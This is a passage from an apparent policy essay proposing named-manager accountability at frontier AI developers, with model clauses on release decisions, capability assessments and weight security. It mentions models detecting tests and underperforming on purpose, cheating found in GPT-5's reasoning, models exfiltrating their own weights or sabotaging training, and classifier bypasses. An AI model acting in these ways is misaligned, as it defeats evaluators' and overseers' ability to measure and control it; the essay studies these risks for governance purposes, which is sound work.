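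Some of the coverage conflated these decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on the release pause and on the internal limits but applies the six-week delay to the public release. Nolan and Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, apply it to training. This confusion is a good reason to record each decision separately. A company could secure its weights and resume training while its misuse classifiers were still too weak for a release.

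Little is public about who made these decisions, which the reports attribute to Anthropic or, in Amodei's words, to "we". Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer are most likely to have made them. But Amodei said that no specific incident had prompted the training delay, and Anthropic (2026) had clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it thought appropriate, even where the policy did not require it. The policy has no separate procedure for such a voluntary pause, so it does not specify who may end one or on whose advice. Who ends a pause matters more than who began it, because ending it adds risk.

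The pause does not seem to have hurt Anthropic much at first. The company had listed on the Nasdaq only on 19 November, and Nolan reports that its shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened after the announcement. According to Deutscher, OpenAI wrote within hours that it had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model, so neither company was holding back alone. A long pause while a rival kept releasing models would be a harder test.

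### The pharmaceutical Qualified Person

European medicines law already requires an individual to certify each batch of a medicine before it goes on sale. Under the EU's 2001 directive on medicines, a manufacturer must always have at least one Qualified Person, who needs a relevant degree and normally two years of practical experience. This person must certify in a register that the company made and checked the batch in accordance with the law and the product's marketing authorisation. The manufacturer must keep the register available to inspectors for at least five years. Authorities can suspend a Qualified Person once they have opened proceedings against that person for neglecting the job.

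This arrangement is attractive for AI because its default favours caution. If the Qualified Person refuses to sign, the manufacturer cannot sell the batch, even under commercial pressure. The Qualified Person can rely on colleagues for most of the underlying checks, so they do not need to be an expert in everything.

The comparison with medicines is limited because the Qualified Person certifies that a batch matches what a regulator has already approved as safe and effective enough to sell. An AI developer has no approved specification to compare its model with. Whoever releases a frontier model has to make the earlier and harder judgement of whether a model like this should be sold at all, using evidence that experts may read differently.

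The Qualified Person is a better precedent for the narrower task of confirming that the teams completed every required test and that the version they are about to ship is the version they tested. Under the model clause, the safety chief already checks whether teams have completed each step. A regulator could add a certificate to that duty and keep the judgement about release separate.

The United States does not require a Qualified Person. Its manufacturing rules instead require a quality control unit, which may be a person or a part of the organisation, with authority to reject a product. American medicines are not obviously less reliable than European ones, which suggests that the power to reject a product may matter more than whether one individual signs for it. This evidence is weak because the two systems differ in many other ways.

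### A record made before the decision

Rosenbacke and colleagues propose something closer to what a release decision needs: a record of every consequential decision about a frontier model, made before anyone acts on it. The record would name the decision-maker and the people who provided the evidence, list any objections colleagues raised beforehand, and state whether the company could still halt or reverse the step. The outcome would be added later. The record would also name anyone who overrode a warning.

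Their conditions are stricter than most company procedures. The owner of the decision must be a person with defined authority, not a committee, function or job title. The challenger's pay and promotion must not depend on the decision going through. The public would see only a summary, while an outside supervisor would keep the evidence and the challengers' names, so that a junior employee could object without facing retaliation. The company would also have to show that someone has used its power to stop a model or tested that power under independent observation, or admit that neither has happened.

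The paper argues that the record should also cover choices made before the release decision, such as which evaluations to run and which incidents to count as minor, because these may already have settled the outcome. That seems right in principle, but a manager who had to sign for hundreds of such choices would soon be signing without reading. It is probably better to make each team responsible for its own choices and require whoever makes the final decision to ask about the important ones.

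A company could publish such records next week without waiting for its rivals, and the paper presents this as a first step towards contracts and then laws. An outside supervisor with the power to halt large training runs and releases would come later. Neither has been tried at an AI developer in the form proposed. The paper examines fifty older mechanisms, from referees to bank supervision, and concedes that the theories it cites do not establish that its measures would work. The case for the record is still fairly strong, because keeping one takes little effort and shows who knew what when the company gave its approval, which is otherwise very hard to determine after an accident.

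### One decider or a committee

If one person makes the decision, nobody can later avoid responsibility by saying the group decided. Largely the same argument led to the banking regime. A manager who knows in advance that they will be held responsible will probably read the test results more carefully.

A single decision-maker may also be wrong, overworked or too close to the chief executive. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a political objection to entrusting Amodei with so much power over the pace of AI, and the same objection applies to any executive whose approval can affect millions of people. A committee brings more expertise and is harder to pressure than one person.

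How much a group helps depends on its voting rule. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of three reviewers has a 70% chance of spotting a fatal flaw in a dangerous model and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one, and that they make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Chance of stopping the dangerous model | Chance of stopping the safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 70% | 10% |
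| Two of three must object | 78% | 3% |
| Any one objection is enough | 97% | 27% |

The last row comes from the chance that all three reviewers miss the flaw, which is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 3%. A majority vote reduces false alarms but improves safety only modestly. Letting any one reviewer block the release improves safety a great deal but holds up more than a quarter of the safe models. Real reviewers would do worse than this, because colleagues who read the same test report and own shares in the same company tend to miss the same things. Three reviewers would be no better than one if they always made the same mistakes.

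For decisions that could contribute to a catastrophe, it makes sense to let several people hold up a release but only one person approve it. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where controllers poll every station in turn and one "no-go" holds the launch. At the false-alarm rates above, a developer could not give every objector a permanent veto, but it could require the decider to answer each objection in writing and send the serious ones to the board. The committee would then advise and challenge the decider, who could not shift responsibility onto its members.

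A manager named as the decision-maker may still become a scapegoat, or may refuse every proposal to protect themselves. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a surgeon can keep a low death rate by turning away the sickest patients. They propose judging the quality of a decision rather than its outcome, much as the reasonable steps test already does for bankers. A manager who disclosed the evidence and answered the warnings should have a good defence if a model they approved later causes harm.

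### A model clause

The following model clause is original and not the text of any law or company policy.

> The holder is responsible for deciding whether the company may take any of these steps with a model covered by its safety framework: (a) start a training run above the size set by the regulator, or resume training, testing or release after a safety pause; (b) deploy the model internally beyond the team that built it, let it act unsupervised on company systems, or use it to build or test a successor; (c) give selected customers access; (d) release it generally; (e) publish its weights; (f) make a change that could alter the result of a capability assessment; (g) loosen a safeguard, for all users or for one; (h) withdraw it, or keep it in use after its approval expires. No step may begin until the holder has signed a record that sets out the evidence, each written objection and the holder's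 answer, any conditions, how the company could reverse the step, and an expiry date within six months. However, the holder may withdraw a model at once and complete the record within two working days. Before signing, the holder must obtain written advice from the holders responsible for the safety framework, capability assessments and the security of model weights. If the holder decides to proceed against that advice, the board must receive the record before the step begins. The record must also state any effect that a competitor's conduct or a commercial deadline had on the decision. If the holder would have refused or delayed the step without that effect, only the board may approve it. Publishing weights always requires the board's approval as well. The holder may refuse or halt any step. Only the chief executive or the board may reverse a refusal, or only the board if the chief executive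 is the holder. The reversal must be in writing, and whoever makes it becomes responsible for that decision. The holder may delegate minor steps under (f) and (g), within written limits, but remains responsible for them. The company must not tie the holder's pay to release dates or sales. This responsibility does not include carrying out capability assessments, protecting model weights or ordering an emergency shutdown, each of which the company must assign to a named holder.

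An expiry date on an approval requires someone to decide whether the deployment should continue. Without one, an internal deployment that the holder approved for a small experiment can continue for a year with a much larger group of users. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest expiry dates for the standing instructions that companies give to AI agents, and the same approach works for approvals. An expiry date cannot undo the publication of weights, which is one reason to take that decision to the board. Withdrawing a model requires less paperwork beforehand, because paperwork should not delay a cautious step, but the holder must still explain the withdrawal later because customers may depend on the model for something important.

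The competition rule needs more justification. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and existing policies let rivals' behaviour affect safety decisions. If Anthropic is clearly in the lead, it promises to delay a highly capable model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but only for as long as it believes its lead is significant. OpenAI's April 2025 framework allows the company to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it first confirms the change in risk and publicly acknowledges the adjustment. These provisions may be reasonable, but they mean that an executive's opinion about a competitor can lower the standard a model has to meet.

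Almost every release decision is made under competitive pressure, so a rule that sent all such decisions to the board would either overload it or encourage managers to leave competition out of the record. The clause therefore requires the holder to record the pressure in every case, but sends the decision to the board only if the pressure changed it. A regulator cannot directly observe whether it did, but can compare the holder's signed statement with emails and launch plans from the same week. A false statement would be much easier to prove than a bad judgement.

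### One release under the clause

Suppose a developer finishes a model in January. In February the holder approves internal deployment to 300 researchers, provided the model cannot edit training code, and sets the approval to expire at the end of July. On 28 May a competitor launches a similar product. The head of product asks for a general release on 15 June.

The head of capability assessments objects in writing. The model is very good at finding security flaws in software, and testers got past its misuse classifier in 6 of 200 attempts, while the company's limit is 2. The assessments team wants four more weeks. The holder would normally agree but is inclined to go ahead because the competitor's model already gives attackers similar help.

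The holder has to write down that she would have waited if the competitor had not launched, so the decision passes to the board. Under a clause that only made her "responsible for model releases", she could have approved the launch that afternoon. The board reads the objection alongside her argument and asks whether anyone has tested how much help the competitor's model gives with its safeguards switched on, which nobody has. The board refuses the general release, and the holder instead approves access for 50 customers whose identities the company has checked. She sets an expiry date in September and requires a new test of the classifier before any wider release.

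On 24 June an engineer adjusts the classifier because it keeps blocking legitimate requests from one of those customers. The engineer considers this a bug fix and tells nobody. A thief then takes over the customer's account and uses the model to break into several companies.

The decision about access is easy to defend from the record. The adjustment is harder to defend, because it loosened a safeguard for one user and so needed approval under (g), and no record of it exists. The holder is responsible for it even though she never heard of it. Her defence would depend on whether she had already written limits that an engineer could understand, whether the software blocked changes to the classifier without a second approval, and whether she had tested that block. If she only circulated the clause by email, a regulator would have good reason to conclude that she had not taken reasonable steps.

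## Responsibility for capability assessments

Whoever decides whether to release an AI model depends on other people's account of what it can do. Under the model clause on release, that account is written advice from the manager responsible for capability assessments. The person deciding will rarely have the time or expertise to find a mistake in it.

### The stress-test duty as a pattern

Financial firms run stress tests to find out whether they would survive a severe shock, such as a deep recession. Duty (s) in the FCA table makes one manager responsible for managing these tests and ensuring that regulators receive accurate and timely information about them. The holder is normally an executive, because the FCA does not list this duty among those it wants non-executive directors to hold.

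Making one manager responsible for both running the tests and reporting to the regulator removes an easy excuse. If the heads of testing and policy split these tasks, then after an error the head of testing could say he never saw the report, and the head of policy could say she relied on the testers.

Copying duty (s) unchanged would not be enough, since a company could run a weak test and still report the result accurately and on time. Banking has separate rules on the testing itself, but AI developers have almost none outside Europe, so a clause for them has to cover the quality of the method too. Unlike a loan portfolio, which stays the same during a stress test, a model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

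### Choosing risks, drawing out ability and running the tests

An assessment starts with a list of risks. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's voluntary Code of Practice that deals with severe risks, gives the fullest public account of how to draw one up. Signatories consider broad types of risk, what they know about the model and similar models, and outside sources such as incident databases and forecasts. They must always include a fixed set of risks.

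The obvious failure at this step is to omit a risk that later materialises. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August 2026 edition of the company's report, Mowshowitz found it odd that Anthropic still excluded cyber risks from its core list, although he understood the argument that they were not catastrophic enough on their own. A clause cannot guarantee a good list, but it can make one person responsible for maintaining it and for recording why each risk was omitted, which makes omissions much easier to challenge.

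Testers then try to draw out everything the model can do, which specialists call elicitation. A model that fails a task in one attempt without tools may succeed if testers give it a hundred attempts and a code editor, and use a version that its developer has not trained to refuse. If testers stop too early, the result mostly reflects their effort and makes the model look safer than it is. The Code therefore calls for a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation. A responsibility for "managing the assessments" does not specify how hard testers must try. A clause could require that testers have at least the tools and computing power of the model's most capable likely users, who may be attackers or the company's own researchers.

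The clause should also specify when to test. Under the Code, developers run lighter tests at trigger points they have set in advance, such as an amount of training compute or access to a new tool, and a full assessment at least before they put the model on the market. An internal model may therefore go a long time with only the lighter tests, so the clause should also require a full assessment before wide internal deployment. The holder's duty should continue after release. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the cybersecurity side of the same report, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a misuse classifier. If the duty covered only tests before release, it would be unclear whose job it was to find that gap.

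Tests also become less informative as models improve. The Decoder, a trade publication, reported that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had trouble measuring Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Only five of METR's 228 tasks would take a skilled person 16 hours or more. If a model completes three of five such tasks, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 15% to 95%, which is nearly useless for judging whether the model has crossed a threshold. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in a later METR post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure as they improve. Someone at the developer needs to be explicitly responsible for replacing outdated tests, because running an easy old test is cheaper and nobody will complain about the result.

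### The report and its readers

The written result, which the Code calls a Model Report, must contain all test results relevant to a severe risk, explain how the developer ran and scored the tests and elicited the model's abilities, and compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk when the model is fully elicited. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection matters because an author who picks the examples can make almost any test look convincing. The developer must justify its view that the risk is acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, so that later readers can check for them.

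The developer must send the report to the European AI Office, which supervises these models, by the time the model goes on the market. It can redact the report only where national security law requires it. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it sends an interim version. It must update the report when something materially undermines its reasoning, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. It must send each confirmed update to the AI Office within five business days, and it must publish a summary of the report where necessary.

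Small errors can occur when an assessment is written up. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report on automated research and found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a negative. METR also criticised the survey's small sample and framing. It agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Under wording like duty (s), the holder would be responsible for the miscount even though the conclusion was right.

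The decision-maker needs the assessment before the decision, and the regulator needs it in time to object. The public can wait longer, but if public reports come at a fixed interval, each one covers more progress as development speeds up. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August report disclosed an internal model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. The August report covered February to July. If models were improving twice as fast as before, those six months included as much progress as a year at the old rate.

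### Anthropic's threshold in autumn 2026

The hardest step is judging whether a model has met a capability threshold, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best recent example. Anthropic treats it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically for reasons that probably relate to automation. To meet the second condition, the company must "observe or expect" progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation is substantially responsible and that the trend would lead to further acceleration.

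Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement in total. A year at double the rate would bring an 81-fold improvement (9 × 9). Researchers who work twice as fast do not necessarily double progress in this sense.

Anthropic's public report in August acknowledged that AI had sped up the company's research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared this with the private version that METR had read. In that version, the company gave a central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested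 that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published its own estimate the same day. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at the company, from 12 August to 29 October, and interviewed about fifteen people. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training data and forecasts, but did not ask for or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

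Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa and Bot Mutiny report that other ways of estimating the change gave a wide range of answers.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
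| Main analysis of an index that combines many benchmarks | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same index, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Same index, with models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR suggested that the figure in the last row may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' capabilities, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. It guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October.

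Another number from the same investigation looks incompatible with all of these. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* how both could be true. Progress comes from compute as well as better software, so doubling the overall pace may require software to improve two to three times as fast. If researchers' labour and computing power for experiments matter about equally to software improvement, labour has to speed up by the square of that number, or four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find, which brings her rough estimate to ten. Her assumptions are simple and the polls were very loose evidence, but a holder who writes "twice as fast" clearly has to specify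 what has doubled.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. The public figures alone are compatible with a rate well below two. The evidence that the August report understated the acceleration is stronger than the evidence for any particular rate, because it comes from two versions of the same document.

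The company's public position then changed within days. In a securities filing from early November, quoted by Cotra, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) reported on 2 November that the company said its current models had not crossed the threshold. METR's findings came out on 5 November, and Cotra argued the next day that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold under its own definition. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic declared the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", rather than on what it had observed from current models.

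The policy's wording allows that. But it had included the words "or expect" since at least July, so a supervisor would want to know what Anthropic expected in August and who was responsible for asking. Anthropic's other documents would not have helped the supervisor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the reports published with two of the company's models that autumn estimated the speed-up at 1.5 times or more and at about 1.7 times.

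### Outside evaluators inside the companies

The terms of METR's work at Anthropic have loosened quickly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under an older agreement that let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part, though Anthropic did neither. For the November assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether a finding depended significantly on it.

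In "An update on independent evaluators" (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's "Our first phase of embedded assessments" (November 2026) describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

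Delay can matter as much as redaction, because a finding published after a release cannot influence it. When outside evaluators test a model already on the market, the Code requires that the developer's disclosure procedure not let it withhold their findings for more than 30 business days, except where publication would materially increase the risk or in a similarly exceptional case. A regulator could apply the same limit to embedded evaluators.

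Redaction is harder to settle because an outsider cannot tell whether a company made a particular deletion for safety or commercial reasons. Anthropic told METR that it was removing information that could accelerate other AI developers. A company worried about a race has a safety reason to do that, but it also has a commercial one. METR noted that the redactions left readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Much of the conflict disappears if the regulator receives the full text in confidence, as the AI Office already does with Model Reports. The public version then needs only to lead readers to the same conclusion as the full one.

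Evaluators also depend on what the company tells them. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an "assurance checklist" that METR gave OpenAI before the release of GPT-5. OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. Evaluators can rely more on such answers if a named manager is responsible for their accuracy, because someone is then accountable for any false answer.

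### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual or deliberately do worse at a dangerous task. Anthropic warns in its Responsible Scaling Policy that AI may become increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing. The limitations section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026) acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

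Suppose testers run 1,000 independent trials and the model never misbehaves. They can be 95% confident that the true rate of misbehaviour is below about 3 in 1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model recognised 400 of the trials as tests, those trials are weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks a situation is real. Leaving them out raises the limit to about 3 in 600, or 0.5%. If the model recognised every trial, the test would set no limit. Even with 600 unrecognised trials, the problem may be worse than a rise to 0.5%, because the trials a model recognises are often likely to be the dramatic ones, such as a chance to steal its own weights, and the rest may barely test for the risk in question.

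Testers have some ways to check whether a model is underperforming on purpose. METR used an AI system to review GPT-5's reasoning. The review helped METR judge that the model was probably not doing this, and it exposed many cases of cheating. Testers can also compare test results with monitored everyday use, or train a copy of the model on the task and see whether its score rises sharply. None of these methods is conclusive, and a capable enough model might defeat them all. In its policy, Anthropic foresees AI systems doing much of the analysis behind a risk assessment. The company would then also have to consider whether those systems had manipulated the evidence.

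As with a release decision, a regulator should judge the holder on the quality of the work, not the outcome. Here that means using a sound method and stating how uncertain the result is. A holder who could be penalised just for being wrong would have a reason to hide later evidence of the mistake. The weakness of this standard is that a cautious manager could write "we cannot rule it out" about everything. Requiring a numerical estimate and a range makes that harder, because a supervisor can compare several years of estimates with what happened. One wrong estimate proves little, but a series of errors that all made the company's models look safer would be good evidence of a poor method or of pressure on the holder.

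### A model clause

The clause below is an original model draft. It is not the text of any law or company policy.

> The holder is responsible for managing the company's capability assessments and for ensuring that the decision-maker, the regulator and the public receive accurate and timely information about them. This responsibility includes (a) keeping a list of the severe risks that the company tests for, with a reason for each risk it leaves out; (b) setting the points in training, internal deployment and release that require a new assessment; (c) ensuring that testers have tools and computing power at least equal to those of the model's most capable likely users, and test a version whose safeguards do not hide its abilities; (d) replacing tests that no longer distinguish between models; (e) investigating whether a model recognised a test or underperformed on purpose, and adjusting the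 result; and (f) judging whether the company has met, may have met or has not met each capability threshold, based on both observed and expected progress. If the company may have met a threshold, it must act as though it has. Each judgement must include an estimate, a range, the best evidence against it and what would change it. The holder must give the assessment to the decision-maker at least ten working days before a decision, and to the regulator, without redactions, before wide internal deployment or release. The holder must correct a material error within two working days of finding it. The public version must support the same conclusion as the full one and mark every redaction. The company must give the holder access to all models, test results and internal forecasts. No one may alter the holder's judgement, but an executive who disagrees may attach a signed statement. The holder is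 responsible for the accuracy of the company's answers to outside evaluators and must let them disclose whether redactions affected their findings. The company may not delay those findings for more than 30 working days. The holder does not breach this responsibility by making a judgement that proves wrong, if they used a sound method and stated the uncertainty fairly. This responsibility does not include deciding whether to train, deploy or release a model, or responding to a test that escapes its environment. The company must assign each of these to a named holder. The holder of this responsibility must not also lead research or product development.

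The rule that a company must act when it may have met a threshold is the most contestable part, because it will produce false alarms. The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company must do in response. Anthropic's own plan for the automated research threshold consists mostly of ambitious security projects, logging of all critical development work, tests of its models' alignment, and public reports with outside review. A company could begin these some months early without much harm. If the company had to stop training, a false alarm would be far more harmful, and a regulator might want to demand stronger evidence first.

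The last sentence follows the Code, under which the executive in charge of risk assessment should preferably not also run the business that creates the risk.

### Who would have answered for the August judgement

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, Sam McCandlish, and its chief executive share the job of approving risk reports. According to Brinsa, McCandlish wrote after METR's assessment that many of its conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said they protected commercially sensitive details that could show other labs how to go faster.

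Under the draft clause, the holder responsible for capability assessments would have been accountable for the August wording. The private version described a factor above two as plausible, so the August entry would have been "may have met", unless the holder could show that the factor and the threshold measured different things. That entry would have come almost three months before the company announced that it had met the threshold. The holder could still have argued that the true figure was probably lower, and this would have been a respectable position if the reasons were on file, even if METR later disagreed.

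The public version would have been much harder to defend. Anthropic could have said that the factor might exceed two without revealing anything about its methods, so protecting trade secrets does not explain the omission. A more senior executive who wanted the sentence removed would have had to sign a statement of disagreement and answer for it.

The November judgement concerned models that Anthropic had not finished building, so no test could have settled it. Anthropic does forecast how future models will perform, and METR saw some of those forecasts. Under the clause, the holder receives the forecasts and must make a judgement on them, so in August the holder would have had to record whether Anthropic expected its progress to double.

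## Responsibility for the security of model weights

If a thief copies an AI model's weights, the developer cannot recall them, and nobody can prove that the thief has deleted every copy. The thief can run the model on private machines, where the developer has no misuse classifiers and no account to suspend, and can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. Withdrawing the model from sale does not affect the stolen copy.

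Theft of model weights undoes other managers' decisions. For example, if the manager responsible for release has limited a dangerous model to 50 vetted customers, a thief can ignore that limit. The duty to secure weights has to focus mostly on prevention, because little can be done after a theft.

The harm fades as other developers publish comparable models. The European Commission's Code of Practice exempts a model from its security commitment if the model is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download. A clause that copied this exemption would need to apply it to each severe risk separately, since a model that is weaker overall may still be better at one dangerous task.

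### What the duty protects

A developer keeps copies of a model's weights on its training clusters, on the servers that handle customer requests, in backups and often on machines owned by cloud providers or partners. The Code calls for a secure internal register of every device and location that stores them. Its security measures apply until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them, so they also cover a retired model in an archive. A developer cannot manage a cloud provider's staff, but it can decide what to send there, negotiate a right to inspect, and remove its copy if an inspection finds problems. The holder can fairly be made responsible for those choices.

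Training code and methods need protection because a rival with enough computing power could use them to build a similar model, and then a better one. The Code's detailed measures mostly concern the weights. Anthropic's non-binding security plans from October 2024 also included limits on which employees could see its training techniques. Methods are harder to secure than weights because employees remember them and mention them in meeting notes and chat messages.

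Few of the many employees who need to use an unreleased model also need to copy it. Under the same plans, researchers would use tools that gave them no direct access to the weights. Anyone who needed direct access would get it temporarily, after giving a reason and getting a colleague's approval. The Code calls for background checks on people who might gain access to unreleased weights, and for a review at least every six months of which people and software have permission to access them.

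AI systems used inside the company need similar limits. The Code lists models among insider threats because a model might copy out its own weights or sabotage training. An agent working through an employee's account may have all of that employee's permissions, so a list of authorised people will not show what agents can access. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) aims to have central records of all its critical AI development by January 2027 and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people and models. A holder who relied on the company's own models for this search would also need a check beyond those models' influence.

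The duty should cover tampering as well as theft. In a policy proposal from June, Anthropic (2026) counted both theft and malicious modification of a model's weights as critical safety incidents. An intruder who secretly altered a model could affect everyone who used it, while the register still showed every copy in its proper place.

### Which attackers the company must resist

No company can keep out every attacker, so a duty to keep weights "secure" means little unless the drafter specifies which attackers the developer must be able to stop. The usual scale comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. It defines five security levels (SLs) according to which attackers a developer could probably stop at each level.

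| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or attack many targets at once |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | The most capable hacking organisations, mainly those of states, in their standard operations |
| SL5 | The very best of those organisations, in their top-priority operations |

Commitment 6 of the Code requires each signatory to write its own "Security Goal" rather than meet a fixed security level. The goal must specify the attackers that the signatory's protections are meant to stop, including insiders and non-state outside attackers, and must take account of its models' current and possible future capabilities. The Code covers hostile states only as "other expected threat actors", which leaves room to dispute whether a goal must include them. A signatory may phase in its protections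 as models improve and may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. But it must explain to the European AI Office how its measures meet the goal and how far they match guidance such as RAND's.

Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework uses RAND's scale, recommending SL2 for several of its thresholds and SL4 for models that could fully automate AI research. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy recommends roughly SL4 once models could replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or could dramatically accelerate AI research. For the AI research threshold, it also recommends that even malicious insiders with the highest access should gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. The intended controls would apply to everyone, including the chief executive.

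These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic states that it cannot commit to following them unilaterally. It recommends security of roughly SL4 for any developer that has met the research threshold. Anthropic has now met that threshold, but its policy does not commit it to that level of security.

*Responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic's announcement of the third version of its policy, cites RAND's view that robust protection against state attackers is "currently not possible" and will need help from national security agencies. If a regulator wrote that level of protection (SL5) into the duty, every holder would be in breach from the first day. A more useful duty would require the holder to state a security goal, justify it and report how far the company is from meeting it.

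The goal should also list the attackers it leaves out. Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard, the source of the protections the company now promises to maintain, previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. In May 2025 Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. The change may have been realistic, but a board could easily miss it in a footnote.

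### The client-assets duty as a model

A security chief normally runs the controls that protect weights, but other executives make many of the decisions that determine whether those controls work. Suppose the security chief wants two people to approve any direct access to the weights. The head of research exempts a team on a deadline. The head of infrastructure opens a cluster whose software cannot enforce the rule, and the chief executive refuses to fund a fix. If someone then steals the weights from that cluster, a duty that simply makes the security chief "responsible for the security of model weights" would leave the security chief to take the blame, despite having had the least control over the cause.

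Investment firms have a similar problem with the money and securities they hold for customers. Letter (z) in the FCA's table makes one manager responsible for the firm's compliance with the rules on these client assets. That manager may also perform certain operational functions under those rules, but must supervise anyone else who performs them, as with the financial crime duty. The FCA also relaxes its usual limits on who can hold a prescribed duty, so a firm can give (z) to a manager whose only approved role is overall responsibility for part of the business. This would suit AI developers, where the best-qualified person may not sit on the board.

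The comparison with responsibility for customers' money has two weaknesses. A firm can often repay money it loses, but a developer cannot undo the loss of its weights. Supervision is straightforward when the manager who holds the responsibility outranks the person doing the work, but a security chief would have to supervise the heads of research and infrastructure, who may be more powerful. A clause for AI developers therefore has to specify what the responsible manager can do as a supervisor.

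### One holder or two

The following draft for a single holder is original and not the text of any law or company policy.

> The holder is responsible for securing the weights of every model covered by the company's safety framework, and the code, methods and records that would help someone rebuild or alter one. This responsibility includes (a) keeping a register of every copy, including copies at cloud providers and partners, and checking it each month against what the machines store; (b) protecting documents and conversations that reveal training methods; (c) limiting which employees, contractors and AI systems can read, copy or change the weights, and reviewing each permission at least every six months; (d) detecting unauthorised changes to the weights; (e) setting security conditions for outside software and for offices and data centres; and (f) writing a security goal that lists the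 attackers the company must resist and those it need not, getting the board to approve it, and having outsiders test whether the company meets it. If another manager runs any of this work, the holder must supervise it, whatever that manager's rank. To do so, the holder may set conditions, inspect records, test controls without notice and stop any access that breaches the conditions. Only the chief executive may restore that access, unless it is the chief executive's own, in which case only the board may. Whoever restores it must do so in writing and becomes responsible for the result. The chief executive must answer the holder's requests for staff or money within ten working days. This responsibility does not include deciding whether to publish weights or directing the response to a theft, each of which the company must assign to a named holder.

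The monthly comparison in (a) is adapted from the client-assets rules, which require firms to reconcile their records regularly with what they actually hold. The deadline for budget requests prevents a chief executive from refusing a request by not answering it, though it does not guarantee the money. The Code similarly requires management bodies to oversee whether people with risk responsibilities have enough staff, money, information and computing power.

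A company could instead divide the duty between the security chief and the executive who controls research. This second draft is also original.

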